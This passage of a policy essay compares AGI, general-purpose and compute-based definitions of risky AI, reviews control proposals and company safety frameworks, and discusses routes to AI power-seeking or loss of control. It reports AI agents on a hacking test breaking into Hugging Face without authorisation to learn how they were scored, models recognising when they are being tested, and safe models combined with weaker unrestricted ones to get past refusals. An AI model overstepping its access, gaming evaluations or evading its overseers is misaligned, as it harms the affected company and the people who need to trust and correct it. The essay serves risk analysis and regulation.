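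How much people lose depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. Bales compares two trading systems. One aims to give advice on a single trade within the next minute, and the other aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has little use for control over society, but the second might find even minor human interference worth preventing. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals as broad as the second system's.

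The scope of a system's goals is different from the breadth of its abilities. A specialized trading system can have an unlimited goal, while a general assistant may have no goal beyond answering the next question. The trading system would then have a stronger reason to seek power, even though it could do far fewer things.

Bales also doubts that force would always be an AI system's best option. Countries often lose less by trading for what they want than by fighting for it. People would probably retaliate against an AI that attacked them, using the AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among those they didn't. Force is most attractive to a system that is strong enough to win but still needs human labour or expects human interference. A much stronger one might have little reason to control people, and it isn't certain that any system would be in that middle range. People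 could still be harmed, however, if the much stronger system competed with them for land and electricity.

### Turning one ability into others

Grace's summary of Bostrom includes the point that an AI may be able to use its strengths to get the abilities it lacks, which challenges the view that specialist systems are safe. If so, the some-domain and every-domain tests might differ only in timing, because a system that passes the first would eventually pass the second.

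Skill at AI research offers the most direct route. A system skilled at hacking could steal money, computing power or someone else's model. One skilled at persuasion could recruit scientists and engineers, and one skilled at invention could sell its inventions and hire a lobbyist. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways an AI system could get people to work for it.

Each of these routes has drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that improving an AI system may take large amounts of computing power, data and trial and error. If a developer needed a huge data centre to train the system, the next improvement might need an even bigger one. Hiring people takes less computing power but creates witnesses. A persuasive system that knew no science might also struggle to tell a good biologist from a confident fraud.

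The system also has to know what it lacks and where to get it. AlphaGo couldn't have exchanged its skill for money, because its model of the world didn't include money. A program trained only to find faults in software might break into a bank's computers without knowing what a bank account is for. To convert one ability into another, a system needs something close to strategic awareness, which requires wide knowledge of people, organisations and technology.

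Breadth therefore matters for loss of control in a way that neither test measures. A system could probably start with excellence in only one domain, but it would need at least a moderate understanding of many others. Unlike a purely narrow program, a typical language model already has this background knowledge, even in domains where its performance is mediocre.

Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar point when they propose using a safe general system to generate training data for a specialist. They argue that the specialist could be superhuman in its field and still unable to escape human control by itself, if its developers choose a field that gives it no expertise in persuasion or hacking. They make an exception for specialists that are agents trying to preserve themselves, because these might cooperate with others or find a way to create more capable versions of themselves.

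### Seven cases

The table applies both tests and Carlsmith's conditions to seven kinds of system. The entries assume that each system has only the abilities described.

| System | Some-domain test | Every-domain test | APS conditions | Main route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Fails, since predicting structures is only one step in research | Fails | Meets none | Misuse by skilled scientists, after much further work |
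| Expert virology assistant | Probably fails, since it only equals experts in one branch of research | Fails | Meets none if it only responds to requests | Misuse |
| Superhuman system that only hacks | Passes | Fails | Has advanced capability; may or may not plan and understand power | Misuse; loss of control if it spreads by itself |
| Superhuman system that only persuades | Passes | Fails | Has advanced capability; may or may not plan and understand power | Misuse; loss of control if it persuades its overseers |
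| System that is average at everything | Fails | Fails | Lacks advanced capability, even if it plans and understands power | Misuse on a large scale |
| Superhuman scientist that only answers questions | Passes | Fails | Has advanced capability at most, if it has no objectives | Misuse; loss of control if someone turns it into an agent |
| Coordinated superhuman specialists | Passes | Passes if together they cover every domain | Meets all three if the combination plans and understands power | Misuse and loss of control |

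The virology assistant is the hardest case for a definition based on beating the best humans. It might know no more than a good professor, so Carlsmith's standard would miss it, but it could still help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. The risk of misuse depends on how much a system adds to what its user could already do, and a system can add a great deal without surpassing any expert.

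The average system also fails both tests. A single copy would be about as dangerous as an ordinary employee, but a criminal who could run 100,000 copies might commit fraud on a scale that no gang could manage. The copies might even pass the some-domain test if they were judged by their total effect.

A system that only hacks or only knows virology could do serious harm, so misuse doesn't require breadth. Breadth also isn't enough to cause loss of control, because a system could know about everything and have no goals. The broad understanding that strategic awareness requires comes closest to being a necessary condition, but some accidents may not require even that. A program that copied itself between computers could be very hard to stop even if it understood nothing about power.

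Still, broad systems will probably be more dangerous in practice. Carlsmith thinks that a system skilled in one kind of research, but not in hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. But he says developers may build general systems instead, because they adapt better when a job changes and are easier to manage than a dozen specialists. Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems learn better when they train on many subjects. The most capable systems are therefore likely to be broad, though breadth is only part of what makes them dangerous.

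Dividing the work among specialist systems reduces the danger only if they don't join forces. Bales mentions that systems with different strengths could seize power together. He thinks this would depend on whether they could reason well enough to cooperate, whether people had anything to offer such an alliance, and whether AI systems could make more reliable agreements with each other than with humans. The vending-machine models were bad at keeping agreements and broke their pricing deal almost at once. Programs that one developer had designed to work together would cooperate much more easily.

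### Removing autonomy or removing goals

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a program that bids in auctions without supervision, a small language model, or AlphaGo. A self-driving car, which is autonomous and competent but narrow, needs more care. He would prevent anyone from building systems with high levels of all three.

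Aguirre's approach would allow a great deal of useful AI, including highly capable specialists and general systems that answer questions without acting. It would also allow people to combine specialists, as long as humans could follow and control what the whole system did. That condition separates the combinations he would allow from the coordinated specialists in the table, which could work without anybody's approval.

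The scheme works less well for misuse. A narrow, passive virology assistant is far from combining all three properties, yet Aguirre says in a footnote that it should probably face stricter scrutiny anyway. The exception is sensible, but it means that the three properties don't by themselves identify every system regulators should worry about.

Bengio and colleagues argue instead that people can lose control of a system only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Intelligence here means acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it, and breadth is one aspect of that. Having goals means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that removing any one of the three properties would prevent most kinds of loss of control. On this view, a system without goals could be general and extremely intelligent and still avoid most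 of these risks.

In the proposed design, called "Scientist AI", one part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use the theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. A cancer researcher might describe a drug and a type of tumour, and the system would give the probability that the drug shrinks the tumour. Its training objective would have a single best solution, the probability that follows from its theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the researcher.

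Predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose may persuade her supporters to stay home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. They also want to use it to check other AI systems, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

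The design is a research plan, and its strongest guarantees hold only if training is perfect. In practice, developers would get an approximation whose mistakes might be hard to find.

A user could also supply the goals that developers left out. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carry out each answer, and tell the system what happened. A short program could automate this. The system would still have no goals of its own, but the combination would behave like an agent. Aguirre similarly worries that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Both proposals therefore depend on controlling what people do with a system after its developers finish it.

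The proposals are compatible in many respects, since both favour capable systems that people put questions to over systems that act alone. They differ most on how capable AI should be allowed to become. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, at least until people know how to control it, while Bengio and colleagues hope their system could help researchers build superintelligence safely.

Whether either approach could win in the market depends on how much useful work requires planning and acting. Bengio and colleagues argue that forming hypotheses and designing experiments can be done without either. Carlsmith warns against assuming that AI needs an ability for a task just because humans use it, and says such predictions have a poor record. But he thinks the usefulness of planning is the strongest reason to expect APS systems. A company that wants someone to run a factory or pursue a legal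 case will get only part of what it needs from a system that supplies probabilities. If its competitors let AI make the decisions, it may feel it has to do the same.

Limiting a system's goals and access seems a more promising way to prevent loss of control than limiting its breadth, because those limits apply to dangerous narrow systems as well as general ones. They do much less to prevent misuse, where the user supplies the goals and often the access.

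### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. If so, they took control of something that would help them with their assigned task, much as the hide-and-seek players did.

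The agents had skill in one of Carlsmith's domains, a task to pursue, and enough access to reach a real company. The attack happened about two months before Brockman and Huang made their claims about AGI, which other people still dispute. It fell far short of disempowering humanity, and METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that the agents were seeking lasting power. They presumably ran on general-purpose models, so the incident provides little evidence about what a pure hacking program would do. But a company that waited to take precautions until everyone agreed it had built AGI would have been too late to prevent this attack.

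## How laws and company policies decide which systems count as risky

Legislators and regulators usually pick out risky AI systems by how many kinds of task they can do, or by something easier to measure, such as the computing used in training or the developer's revenue. AI companies set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Most laws and company policies on advanced AI don't use AGI as a criterion. The same system can count as risky under one of the criteria they do use but not under another.

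### General-purpose AI in the international reports

"General-purpose AI" requires much less than AGI, despite the similar name. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment written for governments, explains that AGI usually means a possible future system, while several existing models count as general-purpose. A model that handles only text can qualify.

In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI as AI that can do "a variety of tasks" and isn't "specialised for one specific function or domain". Their examples include chatbots, image generators and systems that control robots, as well as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2, which models DNA. The series has counted models like these last two as general-purpose since 2024.

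This is surprising, because molecular biology is one domain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues justify it by what people can adapt the models to do. A model trained to predict protein shapes can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind to them, and design new ones. Whether these are different tasks or variations on one task depends on how finely someone divides up biology.

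*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people in May, uses wording that fits biological models better. It covers systems that "can perform or can be adapted to perform" a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow.

Both reports use "general-purpose" mainly to define which systems they cover, and neither treats breadth as proof of danger. The 2025 report notes that narrow AI can also be highly relevant to safety, and it uses evidence about narrow AI throughout.

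### The EU's "significant generality"

Breadth has legal consequences in the EU. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition gives no number of tasks and doesn't compare the model with people, so a model can qualify without reaching even the second level on Morris and colleagues' scale.

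The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The exclusion may apply to the unreleased model that wrote OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, however capable it is, until OpenAI offers it to customers.

Because "significant generality" is hard to test, the European Commission published a simpler criterion in July 2025. Under it, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, describes the draft's compute threshold as a proxy for generality and capability. That threshold was 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final one.

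For language models, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's examples, which has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. Another example has only a billion parameters but used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it for 370,000 hours of chip time. The smaller model is therefore over the threshold and the larger one isn't.

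PPC Land reports that models trained for narrow tasks fall outside the definition even when they exceed the compute threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech would be excluded even if it generates text and its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. The Commission's threshold is therefore a quick test for ordinary cases, but unusual ones depend on the wording of the Act.

The Act also covers single-purpose AI systems used in risky settings, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. For example, a program that only ranks job applicants can face strict rules because of how an employer uses it.

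### Training compute and revenue as proxies

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this label to any general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

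The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The most capable model of 2024 might now fall well short of it, even though it could do as much harm as before. A consolidated version of the Act from July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still uses high-impact capabilities as the criterion. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with these capabilities and take steps to make it safe and secure, even if it releases the model as open source.

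California set a higher threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which its governor signed in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

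The table estimates the chip-hours and rental cost needed to reach each threshold. The estimates scale up the Commission's example of 370,000 chip-hours for 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP and assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Legal effect | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU general-purpose model, if it generates language, images or video | 57,000 | $114,000 |
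| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 5.7 million | $11 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier model in California and New York | 57 million | $114 million |

These costs cover only the computation for the successful training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the full cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

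Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. Two companies could train identical models and face different duties because one has more revenue. The rule exists because a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and auditors that a large company can. But a small company that trains a frontier model could do as much damage with it as a large one.

Sarma and colleagues call compute thresholds "crude" because the same amount of computing can produce very different abilities, developers may stay just under the limit, and outsiders often can't verify the number. The 2026 safety report adds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the main run and from extra computing while a model is in use. A law that counts only training compute would miss the computing done during use. It would also miss the model small enough to run on a laptop that became as persuasive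 as an older GPT-4o once a second model chose its replies.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. California's threshold for frontier models is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so leading models would go from one to the other in that time. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold for this reason.

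Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will take, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

California's law uses compute to select models but defines "catastrophic risk" by what a model might do. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also assess such risks from models they use only internally.

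### Company thresholds for dangerous abilities

Company policies give almost no weight to breadth. According to the 2026 safety report, 12 companies published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025. In these frameworks, companies usually promise that if a model can do X, they will apply safeguard Y.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

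These thresholds measure how much a model adds to what its user could already do, so the virology assistant that Carlsmith's standard misses could easily reach High. OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't become acceptable merely because earlier models made weapons easier to build. Carlsmith's phrase "today's world" doesn't set a clear date for the comparison.

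The thresholds for self-improvement are closer to Carlsmith's standard. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It can reach Critical either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing a sustained fivefold speed-up of progress. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic, which is still well below the fivefold threshold.

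Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a substantial revision that took effect in February 2026, has thresholds for systems that could help produce known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold covers systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. This threshold closely resembles Carlsmith's idea of research that grants power, though Anthropic arrived at it from concerns about international security.

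The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. The table compares these versions with the domains on Carlsmith's list.

| Domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Biological and chemical weapons; AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research in key fields | Weapons of mass destruction; AI research |
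| Engineering | Only where it contributes to the above | Partly, through automated research in key fields | Only where it contributes to the above |
| Hacking | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Persuasion | No, since April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Business, political and military strategy | No | No | No |

Companies often rewrite these documents, so the version matters. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning further changes (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

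### How persuasion left one framework and entered another

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Chen and colleagues criticized how OpenAI tested its o1 model in this category.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's risk categories in April 2025. Under the new framework, a category must involve a plausible, measurable risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, including restrictions on political campaigning.

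Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its policy covers. A model meets the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that leads to severe harm.

The experiments on persuasion partly support each company's approach. AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within months, so a shift in political views may be possible to remedy. But changing a single decision by an auditor or a general can be enough to cause harm, and that decision may be irreversible. DeepMind's focus on high-stakes situations therefore seems better, although it will be harder to test because researchers have mostly studied paid strangers with little to lose.

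In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code, which commits it to these assessments.

### Why strategy has no threshold

None of the three companies has a threshold for business, political or military strategy. An AI system that could outmanoeuvre any general or party leader, but had ordinary skills in biology and hacking, might cross only DeepMind's threshold for manipulation.

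Strategy is hard to measure, which is probably one reason. A laboratory can ask virologists to grade a model's answers within days, but nobody has an equivalent test of strategy. The harm from strategic skill is also hard to identify. Nearly everyone agrees that it is bad for a model to help someone make nerve gas, but a company that uses an AI strategist to ruin its competitors may be doing nothing illegal.

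Some thresholds cover part of the danger from an AI that is good at strategy. Anthropic's policy has one for systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. DeepMind's framework has one for models that can reason well enough about their situation to undermine human control. These thresholds cover an AI that turns against its overseers, but not one that helps its owner take over a market or a country.

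### "Superintelligence" in American law and policy

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*. These commitments concern how a company supervises its work, so a company can carry them out without deciding which of its systems, if any, are superintelligent.

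The executive order of the same month told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but left the legal definition unchanged for now. That definition, which Congress adopted in 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, including spam filters. If agencies follow the order while keeping that definition, "superintelligence" will cover spam filters as well as far more capable systems.

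Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to define artificial superintelligence more narrowly in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, such a system must work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Matching people in most domains is a much weaker condition than most definitions of superintelligence set, and is closer to what Google DeepMind means by AGI.

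The California and New York laws use neither term, so lawmakers could regulate the most advanced models without deciding whether any of them was generally intelligent.

### Replacing AGI with specific thresholds

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that all policy decisions should depend on whether a system can carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, has expert-level knowledge of virology, or can do AI research entirely by itself. They reject "an unspecified threshold for AGI" because AI's abilities develop so unevenly that there will be no clear moment when someone achieves AGI.

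A company can also use a specific threshold to choose precautions, whereas a finding that a model is AGI wouldn't show which ones to take. If a model's knowledge of virology exceeds the threshold, its developer can filter requests about weapons and check the identity of biologists who need full access. The developer can also decide not to publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it and remove its safeguards.

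Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still use the word "superintelligence" because they also argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligent system might dominate every rival. Breadth matters to this argument because military dominance involves far more than hacking and virology.

Sarma and colleagues sometimes come close to this position. They warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it counts as AGI under any definition. They also recommend that governments agree in advance on concrete signs that should make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Recent models can finish tasks of about a working week in METR's tests, so the first sign may appear soon.

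Sarma and colleagues still treat the arrival of AGI as a scenario to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They also argue that new abilities should prompt security measures, while changes in employment and productivity can guide help for workers. A government that waited for AGI before doing either would probably act too late on security and might act too early on jobs.

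### What separate thresholds can miss

Some harmful projects require several abilities. Suppose a criminal operation has three steps: breaking into a company's network, tricking an employee into approving a payment, and planning how to hide the money. A regulator sets a separate threshold for each ability at an 80% chance of success.

A specialist model that succeeds at hacking 90% of the time but at each of the other two steps only 10% of the time crosses one threshold. Working alone, it completes the whole operation with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. A generalist that succeeds at each step 70% of the time crosses no threshold but completes the operation with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Separate tests therefore flag only the specialist, although the generalist is much more likely to complete the operation.

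The answer changes if people supply the abilities an AI system lacks. A gang that could manage the last two steps 70% of the time would succeed in 44% of its attempts with the specialist's help. Separate thresholds therefore work better for misuse than for an AI system that acts alone.

Abilities can also combine across models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without such limits did the rest. Together, the models produced things like hacking scripts more often than either did alone. A company that tests only its own model would miss this risk.

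Supporters of specific thresholds can reply that tests should cover the whole operation. Some company thresholds already work this way. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That takes planning, technical skill and perhaps some deception, but nobody has to decide whether the model is AGI.

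A list of specific tests can cover only dangers that somebody has already imagined. The 2026 safety report warns that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. A broad model is more likely than a narrow one to have an ability nobody expected, because it can do more things.

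Supporters of an AGI threshold can also answer the complaint that it is vague by adding lower grades. *Keep the Future Human* puts two grades below full AGI. Systems in the weak grade perform tasks at an average human level, and systems in the partial grade perform most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. A regulator could require wider testing at each grade.

In regulation, the breadth of a system's abilities seems most useful for judging when testers should look for dangers beyond the familiar ones. Companies should choose which safeguards to apply based on specific test results.

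### GPT-6 Astra and Evo 2

The criteria give very different results for GPT-6 Astra and for a specialised biological model such as Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 and published its weights. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula above gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra | Evo 2 |
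|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the 2026 safety report | Yes | Yes, by name |
| General-purpose model in the EU | Yes | Probably not, since it doesn't generate language, images or video |
| Systemic risk in the EU | Very probably | No presumption; far below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Frontier model in California | Very probably | No; far below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Critical for cybersecurity | Don't apply; would depend on how much it helps someone make a weapon |
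| AGI | Disputed | No |

The entries for Astra under the compute thresholds are estimates. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and leading models have since used far more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

Almost none of the binding rules apply to Evo 2. That may be right, since it can't plan or talk, and its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But anyone with the weights and enough skill could train it further on such genomes. A dangerous successor might also use too little computing to attract attention, and its developer might have no safety framework. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological weapons, but only from a frontier model.

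An agent like Astra could also run Evo 2 as a tool, choosing what to ask for and interpreting the sequences it produced. Testing Astra without biological tools, or Evo 2 without an agent to do the planning, would underestimate what the pair could do. OpenAI could include such tools in its tests, but the Arc Institute can't test every general model that someone might connect to Evo 2, including models that don't exist yet.
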